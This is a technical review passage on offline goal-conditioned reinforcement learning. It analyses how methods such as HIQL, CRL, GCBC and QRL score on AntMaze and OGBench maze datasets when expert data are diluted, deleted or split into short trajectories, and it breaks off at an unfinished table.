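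Relabeling is a plausible reason that GCBC and CRL beat IQL on umaze-diverse. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports that the recorded runs in that dataset have an average score of only 1, on a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible. IQL therefore has very little reward to learn from, while GCBC and CRL relabel goals and don't need any. If this is right, IQL lost more because of the sparse reward than because it uses TD learning.

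In the 2020 tests by Fu and colleagues, conservative Q-learning (CQL), a TD method that keeps its value estimates low for actions missing from the data, also learned from the benchmark's reward alone, but it scored higher on the random trips (84 versus 74). Those scores are averages over only three seeds. Still, a shortage of reward can't be a general explanation for TD methods, and no published test settles the question for the six baselines, because OGBench's reruns leave out umaze.

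### The same data, run again

In 2020, CQL had the best scores in the large maze, with 16 on play and 15 on diverse, and most other methods scored zero. Fu and colleagues argued that the task was still solvable because the data covered the maze's corridors. HIQL later learned from a newer release of the same data and scored 86 to 88, so the task was solvable and the low scores in 2020 came from the methods.

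For *OGBench*, Park and colleagues ran their six baselines on the two large-maze datasets and set the results beside the best-known earlier figures.

| Method | Diverse, earlier | Diverse, rerun | Play, earlier | Play, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 20 | 41 ±7 | 23 | 39 ±4 |
| GCIVL | 51 | 64 ±8 | 57 | 58 ±8 |
| GCIQL | 30 | 64 ±10 | 40 | 55 ±11 |
| QRL | 52 | 37 ±14 | 53 | 38 ±8 |
| CRL | 54 | 79 ±6 | 49 | 74 ±4 |
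| HIQL | 88 | 87 ±3 | 86 | 87 ±2 |

Scores in the rerun differed from the earlier ones by about 15 points in either direction, averaged over methods and datasets. Within the rerun, the gap between play and diverse averaged about 4 points, and no method's gap exceeded the larger of its two ± figures. The direction of the gap also reversed between the earlier figures and the rerun for GCIQL, GCBC and GCIVL. GCIQL, for example, scored 10 points higher on play in the earlier figures and 9 points higher on diverse in the rerun.

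Part of the change in scores comes from how they were calculated. QRL's earlier figures are the best result from any evaluation during training, whereas Park and colleagues average the last three evaluations, so its apparent 15-point drop may not reflect a worse agent. The gains of the other methods are harder to trace to one cause because Park and colleagues tested and tuned many design choices for each. Even GCBC, the simplest of the six methods, has published scores of 20, 37 and 41 on large-diverse from three implementations.

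These shifts are large enough to change conclusions. CRL and GCIVL are about level on the earlier figures, so a reader would infer that learning the behavior value neither helps nor hurts. In the reruns, CRL leads GCIVL by 15 points on diverse and 16 on play. CRL beats GCBC in both the 2022 experiment and the reruns, by about 17 points in the first and more than 30 in the second. Both methods use the behavior value, so this supports the idea that seeking the best-scoring action improves results more than shifting probability toward it, at least when the collector walked purposefully.

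The methods' ranking in the reruns doesn't match how close their targets are to the optimal value. CRL comes second, and QRL comes last or nearly last. CRL's good result is expected because the collector walks to its destinations, but QRL's poor result must come from errors in learning or policy extraction.

The *HIQL* experiments also include hierarchical cloning, which has no value function and imitates recorded subgoals with one policy and recorded actions with another. Park and colleagues report that it succeeded 64% of the time on large-diverse and 65% on large-play, against 20% and 23% for their ordinary GCBC. In the medium maze, the two kinds of cloning score about the same. In the large maze, splitting a long trip into short ones roughly tripled the success rate with the same data and no estimate of value. HIQL's value function added a further 21 to 24 points.

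### One route through the maze

D4RL tests one start and one goal, so all these large-maze scores measure a single trip. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results by goal, which show how much that choice can matter. On OGBench's giant PointMaze, where a point replaces the robot, one method reaches the third test goal in 8% of episodes and the fifth in 96%, while a variant of HIQL reaches them in 49% and 89%. The first method would look slightly better than the HIQL variant if only the fifth goal were tested, but far worse if only the third were.

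Park and colleagues add that D4RL's datasets are tailored to the test trip. By Fu and colleagues' description, this is literally true only of plain umaze, since the robot heads for many places in the play and diverse data. The recordings still contain many arrivals at the test goal. Their average score is above 10 in every AntMaze dataset except umaze-diverse, and a run earns reward only by reaching that goal. An agent can therefore learn much of the test trip from trajectories that end at the goal.

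That weakens AntMaze as a test of stitching. Fu and colleagues intended it as one, and *GoldenStart* (2026) still describes it that way. Park and colleagues list it as a benchmark that does not require goal stitching, citing an analysis by Ghugare and colleagues. The scores fit their view, since GCBC and CRL, whose objectives don't support stitching, succeed in about 40% and more than 70% of episodes, respectively, though generalization by the networks could account for some of this success.

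The ranking of GCIQL and QRL reverses with five test goals instead of one. On D4RL, GCIQL led QRL by 64% to 37% on the diverse data and 55% to 38% on the play data. On OGBench's navigate data for a maze with the same layout, GCIQL scores 34% and QRL 75%. GCIVL drops even further than GCIQL, while CRL and HIQL rise slightly. Park and colleagues present the reversal as a warning against testing a single goal.

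The warning is sound, but the comparison changes the dataset as well as the goals. OGBench's robot has a different walking policy, takes noisier actions and pursues different destinations. If the data made no difference and D4RL's trip were one of the five, GCIQL would have to average about 27% on the other four, and QRL about 85%. Those averages are possible, but a change in the data could produce the same overall results. Park and colleagues' comparison doesn't test the D4RL-trained agents on all five goals, which would show how much of the reversal comes from the goals.

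AntMaze scores also depend on how well an agent has learned to walk. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces HIQL's policies with more expressive ones and finds large gains in PointMaze, but no consistent gain over HIQL in OGBench's AntMaze. The paper suggests that leg control and ground contact limit the results there. If so, two datasets with equally competent walking may give similar scores even when one is better for navigation.

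### What the suite can say about collection

In one experiment in *HIQL*, Park and colleagues removed the actions from three quarters of the trajectories in the data, leaving only the states. On D4RL's large-diverse dataset, HIQL scored 89% without those actions and 88% with them. In a larger maze added by other researchers, its score fell from 53% to 38%, though both figures vary by about 15 points across seeds. The standard large-maze data thus contain more recorded actions than HIQL needs, and a modest change in how they were collected would probably not noticeably affect its score.

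The evidence supports only the narrow claim that, when the same competent walker follows planned routes, it makes little measurable difference to the six baselines whether people or chance pick the destinations. The small gap between play and diverse does not show that the baselines are robust to poor data, because neither dataset comes from a robot that wanders aimlessly or walks badly, and neither mixes good and bad trajectories in known proportions. The umaze pair suggests that a larger change in data collection can matter a great deal to a method that does not relabel goals, but all six baselines relabel them.

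## What happens as expert trajectories are diluted or removed?

D4RL's maze datasets can't be used to measure how much worse a method performs when good trajectories become scarce, so some researchers have mixed expert trajectories with random ones, and others have deleted trajectories from OGBench's maze datasets. A lower score could mean that good actions make up too small a share of the data, that a movement the task requires is missing, or that the networks have too few examples to learn accurately. Mixing changes the share of good actions, but deletion can remove required movements and reduce the number of examples without changing that share.

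### All random or all expert

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, recorded a random and an expert dataset for each of ten goal-reaching tasks. They collected the random data by choosing actions uniformly at random, and the expert data by running a policy that had already learned the task online, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to its actions. Each dataset has two million steps for the harder tasks with a robot arm or hand and 100,000 for the rest, so the two datasets for a task differ in both directness and coverage but not in size.

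Random data are good enough for the easiest of these tasks, PointReach, in which a point has to move to a target quickly. Trained on these data, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) reached the targets but took detours, because it gives slow arrivals as much weight as quick ones. GCSL is the same method as GCBC when no new data are collected. Yang and colleagues' method, weighted GCSL (WGCSL), moved straight to the target when trained on the same data.

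WGCSL also imitates recorded actions, but multiplies three weights:

γᵏ · exp(A) · ε(A).

The first weight favors goals that the collector reached in fewer steps k. The second favors actions with a high advantage A, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual choice according to a value function trained by TD learning. The third keeps full weight for actions above an advantage threshold and cuts the others to a twentieth. The threshold rises during training until only the top fifth of actions pass it. In PointReach, the direct route could evidently be recovered from the random data, but plain imitation missed it. Yang and colleagues report that WGCSL's lead over other methods was especially clear on the hand task and on random data.

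Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*, proposed a different correction, called GoFAR. It weights each recorded step by the ratio

d\*(s, a; g) / dᴼ(s, a; g),

where dᴼ is how often the step occurs in the data for goal g and d\* is how often it would occur under the best policy. A random step that the best policy would never take gets a weight of zero, however many copies of it the dataset contains. In principle, this removes the effect of diluting expert data with random data. The correction is incomplete, though, because GoFAR's definition of the best policy includes a penalty for departing from the frequencies in the data, so a mostly random dataset still pulls d\* toward random behavior. Ma and colleagues tested GoFAR on datasets of varying composition and report that it beat every baseline in every setting.

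### From one half expert to one tenth

Finding where performance breaks down between all-expert and all-random data requires testing mixtures of the two. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) mixes expert and random trajectories so that experts supply 50%, 30% or 10% of the data. It uses two tasks in which a Fetch robot arm moves an object to a target and four in which a simulated hand rotates a block or an egg to a requested pose. Each result is an average over ten seeds.

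They trained three TD methods on all the mixtures. TD3BC and ReBRAC penalize the policy for departing from the recorded actions. MCQ (mildly conservative Q-learning) instead limits the estimated values of actions that the data don't support. The table also shows each method with reachability-weighted sampling (RWS), the researchers' own addition. The scores have no stated unit, so they can be compared only within a task, where higher is better.

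| Task | Method | 50% expert | 30% | 10% | 50% with RWS | 30% with RWS | 10% with RWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPush | TD3BC | 28.2 | 11.8 | 4.6 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 28.3 |
| | ReBRAC | 22.8 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 28.3 |
| | MCQ | 38.0 | 35.2 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 33.1 |
| FetchPick | TD3BC | 28.2 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 31.6 | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| | ReBRAC | 25.1 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
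| | MCQ | 31.4 | 30.7 | 26.2 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| HandBlock-Z | TD3BC | 32.8 | 23.2 | 17.9 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 17.5 |
| | ReBRAC | 28.8 | 21.4 | 14.1 | 35.6 | 25.6 | 15.4 |
| | MCQ | 18.8 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 28.5 | 25.3 | 24.8 |
| HandEggRotate | TD3BC | 34.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 48.2 | 31.8 | 20.7 |
| | ReBRAC | 20.0 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| | MCQ | 11.4 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 8.6 |

When the share of expert data falls from 50% to 10%, TD3BC loses 84% of its score on FetchPush and ReBRAC loses 91%, while MCQ loses only 16%. The results on FetchPick are almost the same. All three methods learn values by TD, so TD learning alone can't explain the sharp drops in TD3BC and ReBRAC.

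The penalty on the policy is a more likely cause. Suppose that in some state the expert always pushes right with a force of 1, while random actions average zero. A squared penalty pulls the policy toward the average recorded action, which is 0.5 when half the data are expert and 0.1 when a tenth are. MCQ needs the push to the right to appear in the data, but not often.

Results with RWS support this explanation, at least for the Fetch tasks. RWS changes how often training uses each combination of state, action and goal, without adding data. With RWS, TD3BC scores 28.3 on FetchPush with 10% expert data, which is as good as plain TD3BC with 50%. So the 10% mixture already contained most of the data needed for the task, but plain TD3BC failed to use it.

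The scheme addresses a side effect of goal relabeling. The random goals that TD methods use for stitching pair many actions with goals they don't lead to, and a policy trained with a cloning penalty learns to copy those actions. Yang and Pajarinen train a small classifier on the learned values to distinguish goals that came later in the same trajectory from randomly drawn ones. Because some random goals are reachable, they treat the random goals as unlabeled examples rather than negative ones. Each goal then gets a weight of e^C, where C is the classifier's output, between 0 and 1.

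This formula lets training favor one goal over another by a factor of at most e (about 2.7) for the same state and action. Surprisingly, such a mild preference raises TD3BC's score sixfold. The weights apply to both value learning and the policy, so the experiment can't show which benefited more.

### Where the sampling scheme stops helping

Yang and Pajarinen write that RWS has diminishing returns when expert demonstrations are few. But in their Fetch results, RWS helps the two methods with a cloning penalty more as expert data become scarcer. On FetchPush, it adds 6 points to TD3BC's score at 50% expert data, 18 at 30% and 24 at 10%. MCQ gains at most 1.3 points from RWS on the Fetch tasks and sometimes loses a little, presumably because MCQ had little lost performance to recover.

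That statement fits the hand tasks better. ReBRAC's gain on HandEggRotate shrinks from 10.4 points to 4.6 and then to 0.8 as the expert share falls. On HandBlock-Z, TD3BC gains 16.6 points at a 50% expert share and nothing at 10%. TD3BC on HandEggRotate is an exception. It still gains 12.8 points at 10%, although its score with RWS is less than half its score at 50%.

One possible reason is that the classifier depends on the learned values, which Yang and Pajarinen acknowledge as a weakness. If 10% expert data is too little to learn good values for the hand, the classifier can't identify reachable goals. Another possible reason is that the dataset contains too few long rotations. Random finger movements probably don't turn an egg very far in a controlled way, so the expert trajectories may be the only recordings of a long rotation. If the dataset's total size stays the same, a drop from 50%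 to 10% removes four fifths of them. Training on the expert tenth alone would help separate these effects. If the score recovered, the random data were doing harm, and if it stayed low, there were too few expert trajectories.

The hand results are also less certain than the Fetch results. The ± figures, which are standard errors according to the caption, are often 6 to 8 points on HandBlock-Z. By that measure, the 16.6-point gain there, which the paper highlights as an improvement of nearly 50%, is only about 1.5 standard errors, compared with nearly 6 for TD3BC's gain on FetchPush at 10%. In another table, ReBRAC with RWS scores 28.7 on HandBlock-Z, not 35.6, which would erase its gain at 50%. The two tables also swap the column labels of the other two block tasks, but TD3BC and ReBRAC lose at least 87% of their scores on those tasks under either labeling.

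The mixture results don't settle the main comparison between families. Yang and Pajarinen tested no contrastive method and name contrastive goal-reaching as future work. They compared supervised methods only in an overall table whose scores match the 50% mixture. In that table, GCSL scores 9.0 on FetchPush, WGCSL 10.5 and GoFAR 21.3. WGCSL's lead over plain imitation is within the error. GoFAR scores well below MCQ's 38.0, so its theoretical correction for dilution doesn't guarantee a strong score.

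The scores of the TD methods in the same table differ even more. A goal-conditioned version of IQL, the closest of them to GCIQL, scores only 3.0, below GCSL. This could be due to its tuning, its policy extraction or its handling of random goals. Some TD methods do badly even when half the data are expert, so it would be too broad to conclude that TD methods tolerate dilution.

### Deleting trajectories at random

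Deleting trajectories avoids one problem with mixtures, since the remaining trajectories are as good as before. Zhang and colleagues put OGBench's navigate trajectories in random order and kept complete ones until they reached a chosen fraction of the data. The subsets are nested, so every trajectory in the 10% subset is also in the 25% subset. They also divided the maze floor into squares half a unit wide and counted how many of the squares visited in the full data were still visited in each subset, a measure they call XY coverage.

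They compared HIQL with their own method, diffusion subgoal planning (DSP), on all the subsets. DSP keeps HIQL's value function and lower policy but replaces the upper policy with a generative model that proposes subgoals. They also tested a version of HIQL that outputs subgoals as full states instead of the compressed code that standard HIQL learns during training. The table gives success rates averaged over five seeds.

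| Maze | Data kept | XY coverage | HIQL | HIQL, full-state subgoals | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-Large | 100% | 1.00 | 87.8 ±1.5 | 88.6 ±2.1 | 92.0 ±4.1 |
| | 50% | 0.96 | 87.0 ±4.3 | 81.4 ±3.2 | 90.2 ±1.9 |
| | 25% | 0.91 | 79.8 ±2.7 | 70.2 ±5.1 | 83.0 ±2.1 |
| | 10% | 0.85 | 19.4 ±4.7 | 39.6 ±5.6 | 52.8 ±6.6 |
| HumanoidMaze-Giant | 100% | 1.00 | 5.0 ±1.6 | 0.0 ±0.0 | 66.0 ±3.4 |
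| | 10% | 0.94 | 1.0 ±0.7 | 0.0 ±0.0 | 44.4 ±4.2 |
| | 1% | 0.50 | 0.0 ±0.0 | 0.0 ±0.0 | 5.6 ±3.0 |

In AntMaze-Large, HIQL's success rate falls by less than a point when half the data are removed, so the standard dataset is larger than HIQL needs for this maze. Cutting the data from 25% to 10% of the original lowers the success rate from about 80% to 19%, although XY coverage falls only from 0.91 to 0.85. Missing floor area is therefore unlikely to account for the drop. XY coverage is a coarse measure, however, because a square counts as covered after a single visit, whatever the robot's posture or direction. Zhang and colleagues note that deletion also reduces the number of visits, local movements and pairs of states from the same trajectory.

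The small number of examples is itself a problem. The 10% subset has about 100 trajectories and 100,000 steps. A million training updates with 1,024 examples each would use every step about 10,000 times, ten times as often as with the full data, so the networks may memorize individual trajectories. The results may also depend on which 100 trajectories were kept, because Zhang and colleagues drew only one sequence of subsets. The ± figures cover only differences between training runs.

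The two versions of HIQL fit values to the same target, so the gap between them comes from how they represent subgoals. The compressed code helps at 50% and 25% of the data but hurts at 10%, where the version without it succeeds twice as often. Methods with the same learning target can therefore differ a great deal in how sensitive they are to the amount of data.

DSP also outputs full-state subgoals, so it is best compared with the second version of HIQL. Its lead over that version in AntMaze-Large grows from 3 points with all the data to 13 with a tenth. The two differ in how the upper policy chooses subgoals. Zhang and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, DSP picks a subgoal w with probability proportional to

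β(w | s) · Q^β(s, w, g)^ω,

where β(w | s) is how often the recorded robot reached w from s within a fixed number of steps, and Q^β is the behavior value of going there. With ω = 1, this is the same reweighting that GCBC applies to actions. The ant maze experiments use ω = 3, which favors high-value subgoals more strongly. DSP thus relies on the behavior value for its route, while HIQL relies on a TD value closer to the optimal one. On data from a robot that walks to its destinations, the theoretically weaker target holds up better as the data shrink, perhaps because errors build up in the TD value.

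The effects of missing data and a weak method are even easier to tell apart on HumanoidMaze-Giant, where DSP reaches 44% with a tenth of the data and HIQL reaches 5% with all of it. More data from the same collector might help HIQL somewhat, but a lack of data can't be the main reason for its poor score. With 1% of the data, DSP also scores poorly, at 5.6%. That subset loses half of the visited floor area as well as 99% of the steps, so we can't tell how much each loss contributed to the drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DSP is competitive on reduced data but still depends on coverage.

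### Deleting one side or one direction

Daval, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL*, deleted data by location. They kept 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the data from the left half of a medium-sized maze. In another test, they removed between 25% and all of the action sequences that moved the robot downward on the maze map, again only in the left half. The robot was a point, an ant or a humanoid. The table shows HIQL's success rates on the full data and on the most reduced datasets. The 95% confidence intervals for the reduced datasets come from only three seeds.

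| Robot | All data | 25% of left half kept | None of left half kept | 75% of downward moves removed | All downward moves removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 79 | 62.7 ±28.4 | 12.7 ±26.7 | 36.3 ±11.6 | 19.0 ±4.3 |
| Ant | 96 | 93.0 ±6.5 | 0.0 ±0.0 | 95.3 ±1.3 | 15.0 ±4.3 |
| Humanoid | 89 | 89.0 ±13.3 | 33.0 ±19.8 | 84.0 ±6.5 | 21.0 ±4.3 |

The ant and the humanoid do about as well with a quarter of the left-half data as with all of it. With none of it, the ant never reaches its goal. If each half of the maze holds roughly half the steps, removing all the left-half data discards about as much as Zhang and colleagues' 50% subset, which lowered HIQL's score by less than a point in a larger maze. The amount of data removed matters less than whether its removal leaves a gap in the maze's coverage. The humanoid still succeeds in about a third of episodes without any left-half data, but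 the interval is wide, so it is hard to say how far its networks generalize.

Removing only downward movement is almost as damaging, even though other recordings should still pass through many of the same places. The dataset could cover nearly every location and still lack the transitions needed for most of the test trips. Without any downward movement, the success rates are all close to 20%. This would happen if the agent succeeded at the one trip in five that didn't require downward movement and failed at the other four, but the averages alone can't confirm it.

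Daval and colleagues ran these tests mainly to check their method, CARL, which they combine with HIQL. CARL learns to match a state and a nearby goal with the sequence of actions that connects them, so the agent can recognize the same short movement in different parts of the maze. It has a contrastive loss but is not a form of contrastive RL. After training its policy in one room of a simple grid with five identical rooms, HIQL with CARL solved the other rooms, while HIQL alone did not.

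This could plausibly help CARL cope with missing data, because the right half of the maze still contains examples of walking downward. Yet when all downward movement is removed from the left half, CARL with HIQL scores 20% for the point, 18% for the ant and 16% for the humanoid, about the same as HIQL alone. The robots probably still have the skill of walking downward, but the value function and upper policy have no evidence that a robot can go down those corridors, and a better representation of short movements doesn't supply it. Daval and colleagues likewise attribute the sensitivity to HIQL's core components.

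The partial removals resemble the two-route example, in which the behavior policy takes the right action with probability p, because deleting three quarters of the downward moves makes them rarer without eliminating them. The ant loses almost nothing and the humanoid loses about 5 points, as expected from a method that depends only partly on how often the collector took each action. The point robot loses more than half of its success rate, which doesn't fit this account and has no obvious explanation, since its movements are the simplest of the three.

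All of the evidence on deletion comes from HIQL and methods built on it, because neither deletion study trained CRL, GCBC, QRL, GCIVL or GCIQL on the reduced data. Repeating the deletion with CRL, GCBC and QRL would be a good test of the predictions for those three methods.

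## What happens when the data contain only short trajectories?

The deletion experiments left the surviving trajectories at full length. OGBench's stitch datasets contain as many recorded steps as its navigate datasets for the same mazes, but in shorter trajectories. All six baselines have scores on both types of dataset. On stitch data, methods that can join trajectories should have a clear advantage over GCBC and CRL.

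### What shortening changes

In the medium and large mazes, the ant's navigate trajectories last 1,000 steps and its stitch trajectories last 200. For the humanoid, the lengths are 2,000 and 400 steps. In a navigate trajectory the robot heads for several random goals in turn, while in a stitch trajectory it has a single goal at most four maze cells away. Park and colleagues say that an agent may have to join up to eight stitch trajectories to finish a test trip. Each robot's two datasets use the same kind of controller and the same action noise.

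The stitch trajectories are recorded separately but cross the same corridors, and no method could join them if they didn't. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as disconnected, which is true only in the sense that they are separate recordings.

Short trajectories give GCBC no examples of long trips, but they give it more direct examples of short ones. When GCBC relabels goals, the new goal is on average 250 steps ahead in a 1,000-step trajectory and 50 steps ahead in a 200-step one. In 250 steps, the robot may have reached one destination and set off for another, in which case its first action had little to do with the relabeled goal. In a stitch trajectory, the robot has only one destination, and most later states should lie on the way there.

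CRL's training examples also change, because CRL uses the last recorded state as the goal whenever it draws a time step past the end of a trajectory. At γ = 0.99, this happens in about 10% of draws from 1,000-step trajectories and about 43% of draws from 200-step ones. What CRL learns from stitch data therefore depends a good deal on where the recordings stopped.

Shortening the trajectories should affect HIQL's two policies least, because both learn from stretches of 25 steps (100 for the humanoid), which usually fit within the shorter trajectories. Only HIQL's value function has to carry information from one trajectory to another.

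### The six baselines on both kinds of data

The table gives success rates from the 2024 baselines, with the navigate score before the arrow and the stitch score after it. Standard deviations across seeds are below 10 points, except for GCBC's stitch score in AntMaze-medium (11) and several stitch scores in PointMaze (up to 18).

| Environment | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
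| PointMaze-medium | 9 → 23 | 63 → 70 | 53 → 21 | 82 → 80 | 29 → 0 | 79 → 74 |
| PointMaze-large | 29 → 7 | 45 → 12 | 34 → 31 | 86 → 84 | 39 → 0 | 58 → 13 |
| AntMaze-medium | 29 → 45 | 72 → 44 | 71 → 29 | 88 → 59 | 95 → 53 | 96 → 94 |
| AntMaze-large | 24 → 3 | 16 → 18 | 34 → 7 | 75 → 18 | 83 → 11 | 91 → 67 |
| AntMaze-giant | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 14 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 65 → 2 |
| HumanoidMaze-medium | 8 → 29 | 24 → 12 | 27 → 12 | 21 → 18 | 60 → 36 | 89 → 88 |
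| HumanoidMaze-large | 1 → 6 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 5 → 3 | 24 → 4 | 49 → 28 |
| AntSoccer-arena | 5 → 24 | 47 → 21 | 50 → 2 | 8 → 1 | 23 → 1 | 58 → 15 |
| AntMaze-medium, pixels | 11 → 67 | 22 → 6 | 11 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 94 → 69 | 93 → 87 |
| AntMaze-large, pixels | 4 → 24 | 5 → 1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 84 → 11 | 53 → 28 |

CRL loses at least a quarter of its success rate in every row, and in AntMaze-large it keeps only about an eighth. HIQL loses at most 6 points in any medium maze and keeps about three quarters of its success rate in AntMaze-large. Park and colleagues conclude that methods that fit the optimal value, such as HIQL, are better at stitching than one-step methods such as CRL. They cite the locomotion tasks with pixel inputs, where CRL leads on navigate data and HIQL leads on stitch data. In the large pixel maze, CRL goes from 31 points ahead of HIQL to 17 points behind.

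### Does the learning target explain the gap?

The PointMaze results support the claim best. CRL drops to zero in both the medium and the large maze, while QRL loses only 2 points in each. GCIVL, GCIQL and HIQL also beat CRL in both. In the giant maze, QRL succeeds in 50% of episodes on stitch data, and the other five methods never succeed. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* reports the same contrast between CRL and QRL in its 2026 experiments, where CRL again scores zero in the medium and large mazes and QRL scores 83% and 77%.

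The claim holds much less well for robots that have to walk. In AntMaze-medium, GCIQL and CRL each lose 42 points, so GCIQL's drop is no smaller even though its target is closer to the optimal value. GCIQL ends up scoring lower than CRL in every AntMaze and HumanoidMaze row except the giant maze, where both score zero. GCIVL beats CRL by 7 points in AntMaze-large but trails it by 9 in AntMaze-medium and by 24 in HumanoidMaze-medium.

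The comparison between HIQL and CRL also mixes two differences, because HIQL has both a value function closer to the optimum and a two-level policy. GCIVL helps to separate them, since it fits nearly the same value function as HIQL but extracts a single policy. On AntMaze-large stitch data, GCIVL scores 18% and HIQL scores 67%. That gap of 49 points is most of the 56 points by which HIQL beats CRL, so the two levels, or the way HIQL represents its subgoals, must account for much of its success. The value function still matters, because the upper policy needs it to choose subgoals, but a fair test of the claim would change only the learning target.

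The reversal between HIQL and CRL on pixels has a similar weakness. Averaged over the six AntMaze and HumanoidMaze datasets with pixel inputs, HIQL drops from 25% on navigate data to 19% on stitch data, and CRL drops from 38% to 14%. GCBC rises from 3% to 15%, slightly above CRL. Since GCBC learns no value function, a method can overtake CRL on stitch data without fitting the optimal value.

### Why cloning sometimes improves

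According to *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained on stitch data must combine information from several trajectories to solve the test tasks. GCBC has no mechanism for this, yet in AntMaze-medium it succeeds in 45% of episodes when trained on stitch data, compared with 29% when trained on navigate data. The scores for the maze's five test trips suggest how GCBC succeeds on stitch data.

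| AntMaze-medium | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | 35 → 70 | 81 → 76 | 63 → 17 | 93 → 43 | 97 → 43 | 94 → 92 |
| Trip 2 | 21 → 65 | 85 → 80 | 78 → 22 | 90 → 61 | 95 → 46 | 97 → 94 |
| Trip 3 | 24 → 21 | 60 → 16 | 71 → 41 | 86 → 72 | 92 → 46 | 96 → 95 |
| Trip 4 | 28 → 1 | 42 → 0 | 59 → 32 | 83 → 80 | 94 → 53 | 96 → 93 |
| Trip 5 | 37 → 70 | 92 → 47 | 85 → 34 | 88 → 41 | 96 → 75 | 96 → 95 |

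GCBC improves a great deal on three trips but almost never completes the fourth. This would happen if it had learned from nearby goals to walk in the goal's general direction, and if the route on trip 4 led away from the goal at first. Such a policy can finish some long trips without seeing them in the data or joining shorter trajectories, but it fails wherever the maze forces a detour. The more direct examples in the stitch data would make it better at walking toward a goal, which fits the gains on the other trips.

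GCIVL shows much the same pattern, although it trains on goals from other trajectories. It keeps its score on trips 1 and 2, but loses about half of it on trip 5 and nearly all of it on trips 3 and 4. Its value function may be too inaccurate to guide the robot around a detour, which would leave its policy close to behavioral cloning.

The results on trip 4 are closer to what the theory predicts. QRL and HIQL lose 3 points each, and CRL loses 41. QRL's result is good evidence that a method without a hierarchy can join short trajectories in AntMaze. However, QRL loses more than 45 points on trips 1 and 5, for no obvious reason. CRL still completes trip 4 in about half of its episodes, which its objective can't explain, so its network must be generalizing from shorter trips, and doing so more evenly across the five trips than GCBC's network does.

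### Scores that have no room to fall

GCIVL appears to be the method least sensitive to trajectory length in AntMaze-large because it rarely completes three of the five trips even on navigate data. Its average score rises from 16% on navigate data to 18% on stitch data. On navigate data, it completes the third trip 49% of the time, the first 16%, and the other three at most 5%. On stitch data, it improves to 69% on the third trip and 23% on the first, and almost never completes the others. Shorter trajectories could have done the most damage on those three trips, where its success rate had almost no room to fall.

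In the same maze, the low stitch scores are weak evidence of how the methods rank. QRL completes the third trip 73% of the time, CRL 43% and GCIQL 37%, but all three rarely complete the other trips. Their averages of 18%, 11% and 7% therefore depend mainly on one trip, which was also the easiest for nearly every method on navigate data. HIQL is the only baseline that completes most of the trips with any regularity.

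In AntMaze-giant, GCBC, GCIVL and GCIQL score zero on both kinds of data, so their scores can't show whether trajectory length affects them. CRL loses 16 points and HIQL loses 63, but both end up near zero, so it would be odd to call HIQL more sensitive. Comparing the fraction of its score that each method loses avoids this problem, but that fraction is unreliable when the starting score is only a few percent. AntMaze-medium is the fairest of these comparisons because five of the six methods start above 70%.

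We also can't tell from a score near zero whether the data or the method caused the failure. QRL scores 50% in the giant PointMaze, so 200-step trajectories can be enough to cross that layout when the agent is a point. The ant has to learn both walking and navigation from the same number of steps, so HIQL's 2% could be due to missing data, errors in its value function or both. Park and colleagues believe that their unsolved tasks come with enough data, but they base this on how much data easier versions of the tasks needed.

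### Learning to dribble from separate pieces

The results on AntSoccer, in which the ant must dribble a ball to a target, are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that optimal-value methods stitch better. In the arena, which has no walls, GCIQL falls from 50% to 2% on the stitch data and HIQL falls from 58% to 15%. GCBC rises from 5% to 24%, the highest stitch score of the six methods, although its lead over GCIVL's 21% is well within the variation between seeds.

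These two datasets differ in more than trajectory length. In the navigate data, the robot repeatedly walks to the ball and dribbles it somewhere. The stitch data contain separate recordings of the robot walking without the ball and dribbling a ball that is already close. An agent that starts away from the ball has to combine the two skills.

Value-based methods can join the two kinds of recording only through states that appear in both, such as the robot standing beside the ball. If the walking recordings rarely include such states, changing the learning target cannot make up for the missing data. The drop in AntSoccer may therefore be partly due to a loss of coverage, whereas in the mazes the short trajectories probably still cross in most corridors.

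The arena scores correspond more closely to how each method extracts its policy than to its learning target. GCBC, GCIVL and HIQL train their policies by imitating recorded actions, with or without weights, and score between 15% and 24%. GCIQL, QRL and CRL adjust their policies toward actions with high estimated values, and score 1% or 2%. GCIVL and GCIQL use the same expectile loss, so the 19-point gap between them is hard to attribute to how close their learned values are to the optimum. But six scores on one dataset are weak evidence, and the pattern doesn't hold in the mazes, where CRL often beats GCIVL. Park and colleagues also changed how they drew goals for policy training on stitch data, which complicates any comparison with navigate.

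### Newer methods

In 2026, *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* reported results on PointMaze stitch datasets for HIFQL, its version of HIQL with more flexible policies. If some recorded robots turn left at a junction and others turn right, HIFQL's policies can represent both turns, while HIQL's can only output a compromise between them.

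| PointMaze | HIQL | HIFQL | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|
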